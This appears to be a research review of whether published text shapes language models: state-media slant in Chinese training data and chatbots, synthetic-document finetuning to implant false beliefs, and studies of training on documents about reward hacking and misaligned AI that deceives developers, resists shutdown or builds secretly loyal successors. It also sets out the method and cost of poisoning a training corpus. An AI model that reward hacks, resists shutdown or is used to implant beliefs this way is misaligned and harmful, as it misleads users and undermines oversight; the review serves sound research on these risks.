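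Even the share of pages on a subject is an imperfect measure. A long article may mention a disputed claim once, while a short one repeats it in every paragraph. An article that debunks the claim may also quote it several times. It would be better to count the passages that assert the claim and those that deny it or give the true account, after filtering and allowing for any text the developer repeats.

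### Evidence for measuring share within the subject

Propaganda's share of the text on a subject is still the best single quantity to measure, because it accounts for how much accurate text the model also sees on that subject. A poison rate for the whole corpus and a raw count of propaganda pages both leave this out. But researchers should also report the number of passages, since ten pages may be too few for a model to learn from, even if they make up 83 per cent of the text on a subject.

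Krestnikov's experiments provide the clearest support. In his main test of a consistent false rule, the largest model assigned the correct solution a probability of 49.3 per cent when the solutions were the same length, close to the half expected from its share. The earlier cautions about small models and the one exceptional rule still apply. Churina and colleagues found that much larger models also gave more false answers as the false share rose, but they didn't separate the effect of the share within the subject from that of the share of all the text.

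Writing style can also affect the result when conflicting claims appear equally often. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, with five texts for each version. When one version was written like a newspaper and the other like a novel, the model gave the newspaper-style version the higher probability about 64 per cent of the time. When one version was spelled correctly and the other poorly, it gave the correctly spelled version the higher probability about 60 per cent of the time. A propaganda site that looks like a newspaper may therefore have more influence than its share of the texts suggests, while clumsy machine translation may reduce that influence.

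None of these experiments varied the number of true and false documents independently in an otherwise normal pretraining run. A direct test could invent several hundred events and write 100, 1,000 or 10,000 true accounts and as many false ones for each, in every combination. If the share of accounts that are false matters, 100 false accounts and 100 true ones should have the same effect as 10,000 of each. If the number of false accounts matters instead, 1,000 of them should have the same effect alongside 100 true accounts as alongside 10,000. The results so far suggest that number matters more while a claim is too rare for the model to learn, and share matters more after that.

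## Can state media make a model more favourable to a government?

Extra training on Chinese state news made two small open models more favourable to the Chinese government. Waight and colleagues ran this experiment as part of a set of six studies, which *Nature* published in May 2026. They also found a lot of official wording in a public training dataset, and found that commercial chatbots described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The evidence that state news caused the chatbots' slant is indirect.

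China is a good case to study because its government's influence on the news can be traced. The Communist Party's Publicity Department sends scripts to newspapers, and the same sentences then appear in many of them. Waight and colleagues use the term "state-coordinated media" for news that the government has scripted or curated, whichever outlet carries it.

### Official wording in training data

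The team searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public dataset built from Common Crawl, for passages copied from two collections of state-coordinated media. One collection contained 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had linked to government scripts. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

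To measure copying, they counted the five-word sequences in each document and calculated

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times that sequence *i* appears in each of the two documents. If both documents contain 100 different sequences and they have 20 in common, the similarity is 20/√(100 × 100), or 0.2. The team counted 0.2 or more as a match. When two research assistants checked a sample of pairs between 0.2 and 0.3, one thought 86 per cent involved copying and the other 95 per cent.

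About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total, matched. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the same rate, but among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword. A model trained on CulturaX would therefore get a good part of its information about Chinese politics in the government's own words.

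Most of the matches were pages that shared some passages with state-coordinated media, often alongside unrelated material, rather than reprints of whole articles. The team thinks this usually happens because standard official phrases spread across the Chinese internet. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news websites, so blocking the state's own outlets would leave most of this text in place. The ten most common sites, which together supplied about 21,000 matches, included a machinery manufacturer's site and a site for reading novels.

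*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article the researchers wrote for general readers in Good Authority, says state-produced news is 41 times more common than Chinese Wikipedia in a typical training dataset. That figure exaggerates the difference because it counts pages containing official wording on any website, but counts Wikipedia pages only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, 0.13 per cent of documents matched, so the fairer ratio is about 12 to one.

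AI companies could have removed such text before training, so the team tested whether commercial models had memorised it. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases especially typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real ending. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic reproduced between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the endings nearly word for word. They completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX no more often, even though those phrases were easier to guess. In a large sample of Chinese web text, 44 per cent of the ordinary openings had only one ending, compared with 6 per cent of the official ones.

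The team chose phrases that models were likely to memorise, so these rates don't show how much state media the models memorised overall. Many of the phrases are slogans, such as calls to strengthen the "Four Consciousnesses", which a model could have learned from a company website as easily as from a newspaper. The test is good evidence that the models trained on a lot of official language, but weaker evidence of where that language came from.

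The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, by which time its models were out of date, so the researchers repeated the work on newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Co-author Solomon Messing reports that these models memorised far more of the official phrases. Larger models generally memorise more, but changes to the test probably explain some of the increase. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and the scoring accepted a match anywhere in the answer instead of only at the start. A longer answer has more chances to contain a match. Comparing official and ordinary phrases within each model is more reliable, and the newer models still completed official phrases at least as often as ordinary ones.

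### Training a model on scripted news

For the direct experiment, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, which had very little Chinese in its original training data. They gave three copies of it additional pretraining on different Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
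- general web pages from CulturaX, similar in length, without any that closely resembled state-coordinated media

The researchers then trained each copy as an assistant on the same 6,706 example instructions and answers, nearly all in English. They asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of a model without the extra Chinese training.

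After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer to almost 80 per cent of the 144 questions, or about 115, compared with 72 expected by chance. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the scripted news totalled no more than 3.3 million tokens. Training on unscripted news or general web pages also made the model more favourable, but by less.

The table summarises answers to two of the questions after 64,000 examples.

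| Extra training | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds power | Yes, to a certain extent |
| General web pages | Yes, under the Communist Party | Yes, with a multi-party system |
| Unscripted state news | No, it has a hybrid system | Yes, but many of the rules are unfair |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |

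The answers about elections show why single examples are weak evidence and the result across all 144 questions matters much more. The model trained on general web pages gave a more flattering answer than the one trained on unscripted state news, and described a multi-party system that doesn't exist.

The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the most useful part of the experiment. Both sets of articles came from state-controlled newspapers, in the same language and quantity, so neither language nor quantity can explain why the scripted articles had more effect. But the topics matched only in broad categories such as local politics. Many of the questions were about national leaders and institutions, which the scripted articles may have covered more, and this could explain part of the difference.

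A win rate of 80 per cent also doesn't measure how far the model's attitude moved, since a slightly warmer answer counts as much as a complete reversal. To check this, the team had GPT-4o rate each answer separately as positive or not. Scripted news again produced the largest increase in positive answers. The team got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

The effect was strongest when the questions were in Chinese. It carried over to traditional Chinese (the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong), Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. In that order, they share fewer and fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training text. English answers also became more favourable, but less so. The effect on Chinese answers weakened when the team translated the assistant training into Chinese, so the main experiment may overstate the effect on a commercial model whose developer does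 a lot of post-training in Chinese.

One of *Nature*'s anonymous referees objected that commercial models are never trained on text that is so uniformly propaganda, and that government text is a small part of all Chinese text. Waight and colleagues replied that government text is a large part of the text about leaders and institutions, and that their model went through assistant training after the propaganda. They accepted that the experiment does not reproduce commercial training. They also warned in Good Authority that recently added documents have more influence on a model.

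The objection is important because it is still unresolved, for false facts, whether the number of documents or their share of the text matters more. CulturaX contains almost 500 times as many matching documents as the 6,400 examples that changed Llama's answers, so commercial models have probably been trained on more than enough if the number matters more. But in CulturaX those documents are mixed with 186 million others, while in the experiment scripted news made up all of the new text and probably most of the Chinese text about Chinese politics that the model had ever been trained on. If the share matters more, we can't infer from the experiment how large the effect would be at 2 or even 24 per cent. The minimum number of examples needed is also unknown, because the experiment has no result for fewer than 6,400.

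### The same questions in Chinese and English

If official text has influenced commercial models mainly in Chinese, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this first on GPT-3.5. They asked it 70 questions about China in both languages, then translated the answers so that each pair was in a single language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language each question had been asked in, chose the answer in each pair that was more positive about its subject. On average, 75.3 per cent of them picked the answer to the Chinese-language question. For 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance.

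The team then used language models as judges to compare four chatbots. The answer to the Chinese question was more favourable to China 68.8 per cent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. The larger model from each company showed the bigger difference. Correcting the judges' scores with a sample of human judgements barely changed the estimates.

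Other researchers had already found differences of this kind. For example, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues in which GPT models took more pro-China positions in Chinese than in English on subjects such as the trade war with the United States. The same *Nature* referee therefore thought the result was not new, and found it unsurprising because models reproduce their training data. The authors replied that the result was not inevitable, because either of two things could have removed the difference. Models use many of the same weights for every language, and companies train their chatbots towards values that the authors suspect are generally unsympathetic to authoritarian governments.

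The pattern also holds for questions from ordinary people. The team took 822 prompts about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four chatbots were more favourable in Chinese. The team estimated, though, that only about 1.7 per cent of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. In about half of those, the user wanted help producing something, such as a school essay. These users may never notice a slant, because they aren't asking for the chatbot's opinion, but they may pass it on in what they write.

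A developer's choices can affect a model's answers more than the language of the question does. When asked in the same language, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 answered more favourably about China than GPT-4o 99 per cent of the time. The difference could reflect Chinese regulation, the company's post-training or its choice of data.

For the newer models, *Cross-Model Audit* ranks each combination of model and language with the Bradley–Terry method, which is also used to rank chess players. It assigns each combination a strength *s* so that the chance of A giving a more favourable answer than B is

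P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Messing found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the model most favourable to China in both English and Chinese, and that its English answers included official slogans such as "whole-process people's democracy". The difference between the two languages was small because the model was so favourable in both, so a small difference doesn't necessarily mean that a model is neutral. All the newer models were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

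Refusals can distort this kind of comparison. *Model Audit* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more than a fifth of the questions in at least one language. Under the original scoring, a refusal was usually judged less favourable than a real answer, so a model that refused more often in English would have looked more favourable in Chinese. The repetition therefore leaves out any question that the model refused in either language.

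### Press freedom in 37 countries

To see whether the pattern extends beyond China, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of its national language, so one government's control over the press can affect much of the text available in that language. They asked the four older chatbots about 134 questions on each country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index from Reporters Without Borders.

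The less free a country's press, the more often the chatbots gave the more favourable answer in the national language. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, while the GPT models tended to be slightly less favourable in the national language. The trend was clear for questions about countries and their institutions but much weaker for questions about leaders. The paper attributes the weaker trend to Claude's reluctance to judge politicians. Another possible reason is that the list of leaders included opposition figures, and praising them does not favour the government.

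For the newer models, Messing gives a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourability in the national language. Squared, this means that a straight line based on press freedom accounts for about 79 per cent of the variation in favourability between countries. The figure covers 38 countries, probably because *Cross-National Audit* adds China as a reference point. The correlation measures how closely the countries fit a line, not how steep the line is. Each country's score is an average over many questions, which removes much of the random variation and makes a high correlation more likely.

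The correlation with press freedom could have other causes. Countries with a free press also tend to be richer, and models may write less well in the languages of poorer ones. The team checked for general differences between languages by asking about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages. If models were simply more flattering in Turkmen or Tajik, they should have been more flattering about the United States too. In these answers, the relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared, although chatbots tended to be somewhat more favourable to China in the languages of less free countries. The amount of text in a language is also unlikely to explain the correlation by itself, because Estonian and Icelandic are small languages too, and Estonia and Iceland have a fairly free press.

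The trend also held when the team used Spanish instead of English as the comparison language. With Chinese, it held for every model except Claude Sonnet. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on something peculiar to English-language writing about foreign governments.

### Could something else explain the slant?

Chinese speakers may sincerely think better of China's government than English speakers do. A model that learned their opinions would give more favourable answers in Chinese even if the government had never scripted an article. The training experiment gives this explanation some support, because general Chinese web pages also made Llama more favourable to China after the team removed the pages closest to state media. Some people who wrote the remaining pages presumably meant what they said, but others may have been repeating official phrases too short to count as a match,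 or avoiding criticism that could get them into trouble.

Honest opinion can't easily explain why scripted news had a larger effect than general web pages, or why millions of pages share long sequences of words with official articles. So state media probably causes some of the slant in commercial chatbots, but nobody has measured how much. A more direct test would be to train otherwise identical models, one on independent Chinese-language journalism from outside the mainland, one on personal writing from inside it, and one on state news, with the same amount of text about each political subject. Comparing the first two models would give a better idea of the effect of opinion and self-censorship.

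Translation is a less convincing explanation. A Chinese word for "autocracy" might be milder or harsher than the English one, and translating an answer might change its tone. But the model judges assessed each pair of answers in both English and Chinese. The team also asked the same questions about other countries, and the answers about Britain and the United States were not consistently more favourable in Chinese. GPT-4o was somewhat more favourable to the United States in Chinese, though, so a little of its 84 per cent for China may come from a generally warmer tone in Chinese.

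Post-training is harder to rule out. A company might put more effort into balanced answers in English than in other languages, so the influence of pretraining would be more visible in those other languages. That would help to explain why the slant persists, but something in the pretraining text would still have to create it. Post-training could also create a slant by teaching a model to give the answers that speakers of a language seem to want. The audits can't distinguish this from the effect of state media, because the companies don't disclose enough about their pretraining data or post-training.

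Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media explains all six results together better than any rival explanation does. They seem to be right about the direction of the effect. Its size in commercial chatbots is much less certain, because the only experiment that changed the training text used small models now well behind the leading ones.

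### Censorship and languages with few independent sources

The training experiment tested the effect of publishing favourable text, but not of removing criticism. The 37-country study does not separate the two effects, because governments that control the press usually do both.

The team compared its results with five other measures from V-Dem, a research project that rates political systems, including how often governments censor the internet, how far they respect freedom of expression, and whether they can technically block websites. The results were similar for nearly all of them but weaker for technical ability. This makes sense because a government that can block websites may choose not to, while Haiti has little ability to block anything but still has limited press freedom. The measures overlap too much to show whether censorship or state publishing has more influence on models. An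 experiment could separate the two effects by removing articles critical of a government from one copy of a model's training data and adding the same number of favourable articles to another.

Independent reporting can also be scarce in training data for reasons other than censorship. FDD (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, points out that prominent Western news sites often block AI crawlers and charge readers, while state media is free. Waight and colleagues add that state-owned outlets have less need for paywalls because they have escaped much of the financial pressure on independent newspapers.

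State media should have the most effect in languages with few independent sources. Few people outside Turkmenistan publish in Turkmen, for example, whereas journalists in dozens of countries write about the British government in English. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats its main phrases consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. The 37-country study deliberately chose languages that are largely confined to one country, so its results may not apply to Arabic or Spanish, which many countries share. It also leaves out Russia, presumably because so many Russian speakers live elsewhere, but TildeOpen LLM's developers still thought it necessary to filter their Russian text.

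The team also tested a subject unrelated to propaganda by asking three models when children should receive particular vaccines, using the main languages of 59 countries. The models gave the American schedule between 65 and 78 per cent of the time. For vaccines where a country's advice differs from America's, GPT-4o gave the local answer an estimated 8 per cent of the time if 60 per cent of the language's speakers lived in that country, and almost 17 per cent if 98 per cent did. This suggests that health ministries also have more influence on models in languages spoken mainly in one country. Local answers were still rare, so American information seems to dominate even in those languages.

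The scripted articles date from 2012 to 2022, and ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so nearly all of them came too early to be aimed at chatbots. This supports the authors' view that the influence so far has been unintentional. In Good Authority, they write that they have no evidence of past attempts to influence models on purpose. A government that wanted to influence models, and already ran a large domestic press, would need to do little more than keep its articles free and open to crawlers.

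### Why this is evidence about stance rather than values

These studies are the strongest evidence so far that a large body of published text can change how favourably a model describes a government. Earlier experiments on preferences used researchers' own texts about products such as cars or printers, and the models mostly had no strong view of these. Waight and colleagues used news that a government had actually published, on a contested political subject, and compared it with equal amounts of other text in the same language. They then found a matching slant in widely used chatbots. The evidence that more text has more effect is weaker, because the main result already appeared with the smallest amount of text they measured.

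But there is little sign that the models came to value authority more in general. After Llama's extra training, its answers about other countries changed much less than its answers about China. A general preference for strong government should have made it more favourable to Russia and North Korea as well. Some of the commercial chatbots were more favourable to those two countries in Chinese than in English, but this could be because Chinese state media presents them as China's friends.

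The difference between languages also makes a change in values less likely. If a model had come to care more about order than about individual freedom, that preference would probably show in English too, even if less clearly. Instead, the models seem to have learned to talk about the same government differently in different languages.

Waight and colleagues asked the retrained models about named countries, leaders and institutions, such as whether China's courts are trustworthy or whether Mao did more good than harm. They did not ask about authority in workplaces, schools or families, so their results could not show whether retraining changed the models' views on those.

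## Can published text give a model different moral values?

By training models on documents, researchers have changed the moral choices the models make, but it's less clear that the models acquired new values in general. In all of these experiments, the researchers produced the documents themselves, usually with another language model's help, rather than using real propaganda. Most of the researchers wanted to make AI systems safer or kinder.

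### How a description can change behaviour

Post-training, or just a prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant", can make a model write as an assistant. The model then predicts what an assistant would do based on its training text. If thousands of articles report that AI assistants decline to criticise judges, the model learns this as a fact about AI assistants. When a user later asks for an opinion of a court ruling, the model is more likely to refuse politely, even though none of the articles contained an instruction to refuse.

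Training a model on documents about reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task) can make the behavior more or less common. Anthropic researchers Hu, Wright and colleagues showed this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude, Anthropic's own model, tends to reward hack, but contained no demonstrations of it.

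Text seems to change a model's values more when it describes how AI systems behave. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, generated two sets of 5,400 documents that favoured animal welfare. One set added that AI systems trained to be helpful, honest and harmless naturally develop empathy for non-human beings, while the other did not mention AI. Models trained on the first set showed noticeably more compassion for animals than models trained on the second. A publisher who wants to change how chatbots behave may therefore have more effect by writing about chatbots than by praising the value itself. The Pravda network's articles mostly do not discuss AI.

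Pretraining also teaches a model to tell moral concerns apart. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of base models, which have had no post-training, and found a distinct pattern for each of the five concerns in moral foundations theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). These patterns don't show which concerns a model favours, because a model needs a concept of loyalty to write either a traitor or a patriot convincingly.

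### Implanting a belief with synthetic documents

Most of these experiments use some form of synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which Rowan Wang and colleagues described in April 2025. The researcher writes several paragraphs about a world in which a chosen claim is true. A language model then proposes suitable kinds of document, such as news reports, academic papers and textbook chapters, and writes and revises thousands of documents. Finally, the researcher trains another model to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining.

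Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a model holds a claim implanted in this way. For each of 24 false claims, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests covered three things:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the claim in tasks that never mention it, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget?
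- **Robustness.** Does it keep the claim after hearing that its training included something false, or after another model has argued against it for four turns?
- **Internal representation.** Do probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, classify the claim as true?

Most of the implanted claims did well on all three, but the most absurd ones didn't. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event dated after the model's original training data ended.

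Beliefs usually began to change after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. With the total fixed at 40,000, making the documents more varied hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model much more likely to apply the claim elsewhere. A network that republishes the same few texts might therefore teach a model to repeat a story without much affecting its other answers.

Models learned a claim about equally well whether the documents attributed it to famous institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests. Brazilek and Tidmarsh, however, found appeals to trusted institutions especially effective at increasing compassion, but they give no figures. The first finding is better evidence because it comes from a controlled comparison, although that comparison concerned facts rather than values.

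Slocum and colleagues tested only factual claims and list normative beliefs (beliefs about what is right or desirable) as a subject for later work.

### Good and bad examples of AI behaviour

In the largest experiment on behaviour, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For some models, about 1 per cent of the text at both stages was synthetic documents about AI systems facing difficult choices. The AI in these documents either behaved well or was "misaligned", meaning it pursued goals its developers didn't intend, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

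The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The team based 2,671 of the questions on articles and similar material about AI safety, and generated an average of about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents for each. It based the other 1,503 on textbooks and generated no documents for them, to see whether any effect extended to new situations. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned option.

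| Training text | Article questions | Held-out textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With 1% bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| With 1% good examples | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that extended to the held-out questions, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not. The misaligned share could have risen to 100 per cent, so an upper limit doesn't explain the weaker effect of the bad examples. A model would get about 51 per cent by guessing between two options.

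One plausible explanation is that the web already contains a lot of writing about dangerous AI, so a little more added nothing new, while detailed accounts of AI systems behaving well under pressure were scarce. Models trained without most text about AI also made fewer misaligned choices, which fits this explanation. The good options may also have been easier to learn because they resemble one another. They tend to involve honesty and deference to human overseers, while the bad ones range from hoarding computing power to flattering users.

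Bad examples may have a larger effect than the 51 per cent suggests. The misaligned share for that model fell substantially early in midtraining, even though the bad examples continued, and Tice and colleagues could not explain why. When they added bad examples only near the end of training, misaligned choices in the base model rose further.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the method to make models worse, but they consider the effect of bad examples modest. They also note that any technique for shaping a model's values could serve a bad actor's values. This second point matters more for propaganda, because a government that wanted deferential chatbots would publish stories about a responsible AI that decides not to criticise the authorities for the sake of social harmony, rather than stories about treacherous machines. Such stories would have the same form as the good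 examples, which were the ones that worked. It's unknown whether models would learn a contested value as readily as honesty, which much of their other training text already praises.

The kind of text also mattered. Tice and colleagues added stories with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. These worked much less well than documents about specific dilemmas. Stories devote many of their words to plot and scenery. The dilemma documents were also more like the test questions, which may partly explain why they worked better.

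### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose compassion for animals partly because AI companies give it little attention, so other training was less likely to obscure the result. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents resembling institutional reports. The documents presented concern for welfare as something competent organisations and AI systems naturally have, and associated it with efficiency and innovation. They contained no statement that anyone ought to care about animals. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on about as many example conversations in which an assistant gave compassionate answers.

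On a test of reasoning about animal welfare, the model trained on documents scored 76.8 per cent and the one trained on conversations scored 40.4 per cent. This is weak evidence that documents are a better way to teach values, because the document model learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens (5.12 million against 0.19 million). The conversation model had fewer because, as is standard, it learned only from the assistant's replies, which were short.

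The test has only 26 questions, and the researchers developed it alongside the training method. They ran it 30 times, which reduces random variation in the answers but doesn't make the questions more representative. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, marked the answers, and the researchers haven't yet checked its marks against those of human experts.

The marker, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also wrote the training documents, so it may have given higher marks to answers that resembled its own writing. In a separate comparison, training on Gemini's documents produced a score of 46.7 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5's documents and 37.3 per cent for Grok-4-Fast's, all written from the same templates. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini's documents were better, but a marker's bias towards its own style would produce the same result. Using a different model as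 the marker would help settle this.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh also produced documents in the same way about urban density, a subject they considered politically similar, and used them to train a control model. The model trained on animal documents scored 55.7 per cent on the animal test, and the control scored 44.8 per cent. This 11-point difference probably reflects the effect of the content better than the gap between 77 and 40, though differences in training between the experiments may partly explain why it is smaller.

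Training on the animal documents also increased the model's compassion for humans, whom the documents never mentioned. This is the most interesting result, because a value should extend beyond the subject of the training text. But the test of human compassion had only 15 questions, and the researchers made many statistical comparisons without adjusting for how many they made, which makes chance findings more likely. The same training had no significant effect on tests of power-seeking or of willingness to accept human correction.

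### Changing choices by teaching facts

A publisher may be able to change a model's moral choices without writing about morality or AI behaviour. In *Teach reality, not ethics*, Northen and Wang (2026) trained five models on about 12 million tokens, including ordinary text to preserve the models' other abilities. The main documents retold real scientific papers about people's dependence on ecosystems, damage that can't be reversed, and solutions from biology that are useful to AI itself.

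In the tests, models made decisions about resources such as timber and water while the researchers increased the pressure, from a neutral request to a threat to shut the model down. Before the extra training, Llama 3.3 70B made 70 harmful decisions out of 300, all at the two highest levels of pressure. Afterwards it made none. But these decisions were repeated answers to only five scenarios. When the trained model chose from a fixed list of options in 22 other scenarios, it still chose a harmful one 64 per cent of the time at the two highest levels. Phi-4, a smaller model, improved greatly on the first test but barely on the second.

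Documents in the same style but without the ecology did not improve a smaller model's choices, so the content probably mattered. But Northen and Wang did each training run only once, and the size of the effect depended heavily on which test they used.

Even a reliable change in behaviour here wouldn't prove that the models' values had changed, because new beliefs can also change behaviour. A model that already values people's welfare will protect a wetland more readily once it believes that the wetland prevents floods. Similarly, if propaganda convinced a model that independent newspapers cause riots, the model might recommend closing them because it already values public safety. The effect would look like an authoritarian value, but correcting the false belief might remove it.

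### Values or learned phrasing?

A model can learn to talk about a value without acting on it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, showed this in an invented world where an AI chooses ships for trade routes. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a charter that sometimes required choosing a more expensive ship, then gave two copies slightly different practice examples. When the charter conflicted with profit, one copy followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the other 13 per cent. In conversation, both copies knew the charter and endorsed it about equally, so a test that only asked about their principles would have missed the difference.

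Another model in the study sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the profitable ship anyway.

Training also carried over only partly to charter rules that the practice examples left out. The examples demonstrated five of the seven rules. For the other two, training on the charter documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller model. The improvement was smaller when Baines and colleagues replaced documents that showed an AI following these two rules with documents that only described them. Accounts of an AI acting on a value may therefore have more influence than essays praising it.

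A related weakness of the test by Tice and colleagues is that a model could do well by learning what the right answer usually sounds like. They wrote no documents for the textbook questions, but the same model generated these questions and the others, and both sets offered the same kind of choice and concerned the same risks. On a separate personality test, the good examples reduced manipulative and callous answers but hardly changed broader traits such as openness and agreeableness, which suggests a fairly narrow effect.

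In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI tested some of the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 340 million tokens of good examples and another on the same amount of bad examples, then trained both to reason through problems. The copy trained on good examples still did better on the questions from Tice and colleagues, but by a smaller margin. Neither copy was consistently better in more realistic conversations and tasks, and the copy trained on bad examples scored higher on one test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of AI misbehaviour may make the issue more prominent to a model, whichever choice the AI in the document makes.

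There is better evidence that documents can teach a general preference when later training includes examples that the documents help explain. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that gave different reasons for the same taste in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One set attributed it to a preference for affordable things, the other to a preference for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had less effect without the cheese conversations.

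This result matters for propaganda because developers' examples can often be interpreted in more than one way. An assistant that declines to insult a president might be avoiding abuse, respecting authority or staying out of politics. If enough published text explained such refusals as respect for authority, a model might learn to respect authority from examples its developer had chosen for another reason. But the cheese experiment gave each copy only one explanation, while a propagandist's explanation would have to compete with the developer's and with everything else written on the subject.

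Political attitudes can also spread beyond the subjects in the training text. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The effect of the training was weaker on questions further from the original subjects, but it still changed the models' behaviour on a task designed to detect gender bias. The models were trained on conversations instead of web pages, so this result is only indirect evidence about published text.

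### Predicting which other values will change

If training a model on one value changes others, it would help to know in advance which ones. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, using 66 values from the published constitution that Anthropic uses to guide Claude. They trained models on one value at a time and tested them on dilemmas where two values conflicted. This tests values better than asking a model what it believes, because the model has to choose one value over the other.

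Let *a* be a model's average score for following a value before training on a different value, and *a′* its score afterwards. The measure of spread is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises, or (a′ − a)/a if it falls

If training on loyalty raises a model's score for obedience from 0.6 to 0.8, G is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, because the score has risen by half the amount still possible. If the score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, G is −0.5.

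Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects before training. Predictions based on comparing the written descriptions of two values barely correlated with the actual results (0.05). The best methods compared a model's internal activity when it followed a value with its activity when it went against it. If two values produced similar differences, training on one tended to strengthen the other. These methods reached a correlation of 0.45, where the highest possible for predictions of this kind was about 0.89.

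A correlation of 0.45 is useful but leaves much unexplained. It also comes from training on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers, so it may not hold for web documents. Still, the failure of the written descriptions suggests that propagandists and developers can't tell from a value's name what else will change. For example, text promoting loyalty to the state might unintentionally affect a model's honesty or compassion. The method could help investigators decide which values to test in a model trained on such text.

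### How much text would it take?

The Pravda network publishes far too little to match the share of text that Tice and colleagues used. At its early 2025 rate of 3.6 million articles a year, and assuming 500 tokens per article, a year's output comes to

3,600,000 × 500 = 1.8 billion tokens

The articles would make up 0.012 per cent of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about 80 times less than 1 per cent. That assumes every article reaches the training data. If only 1.5 per cent did, the upper estimate for the network's English site, the share would be about 0.00018 per cent, more than 5,000 times less than 1 per cent. The articles are also mostly about war and politics, while all the documents in the experiment were about how AI systems behave.

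To supply 1 per cent of such a corpus, a publisher would need 150 billion tokens, or 300 million articles of the same length. At 10,000 articles a day, this would take 82 years. Generating the articles would not be very expensive, but getting them into the training data would be much harder. Slocum and colleagues put the cost of generating 20 million tokens at $16 to $80, depending on the model, so 150 billion would cost roughly $120,000 to $600,000.

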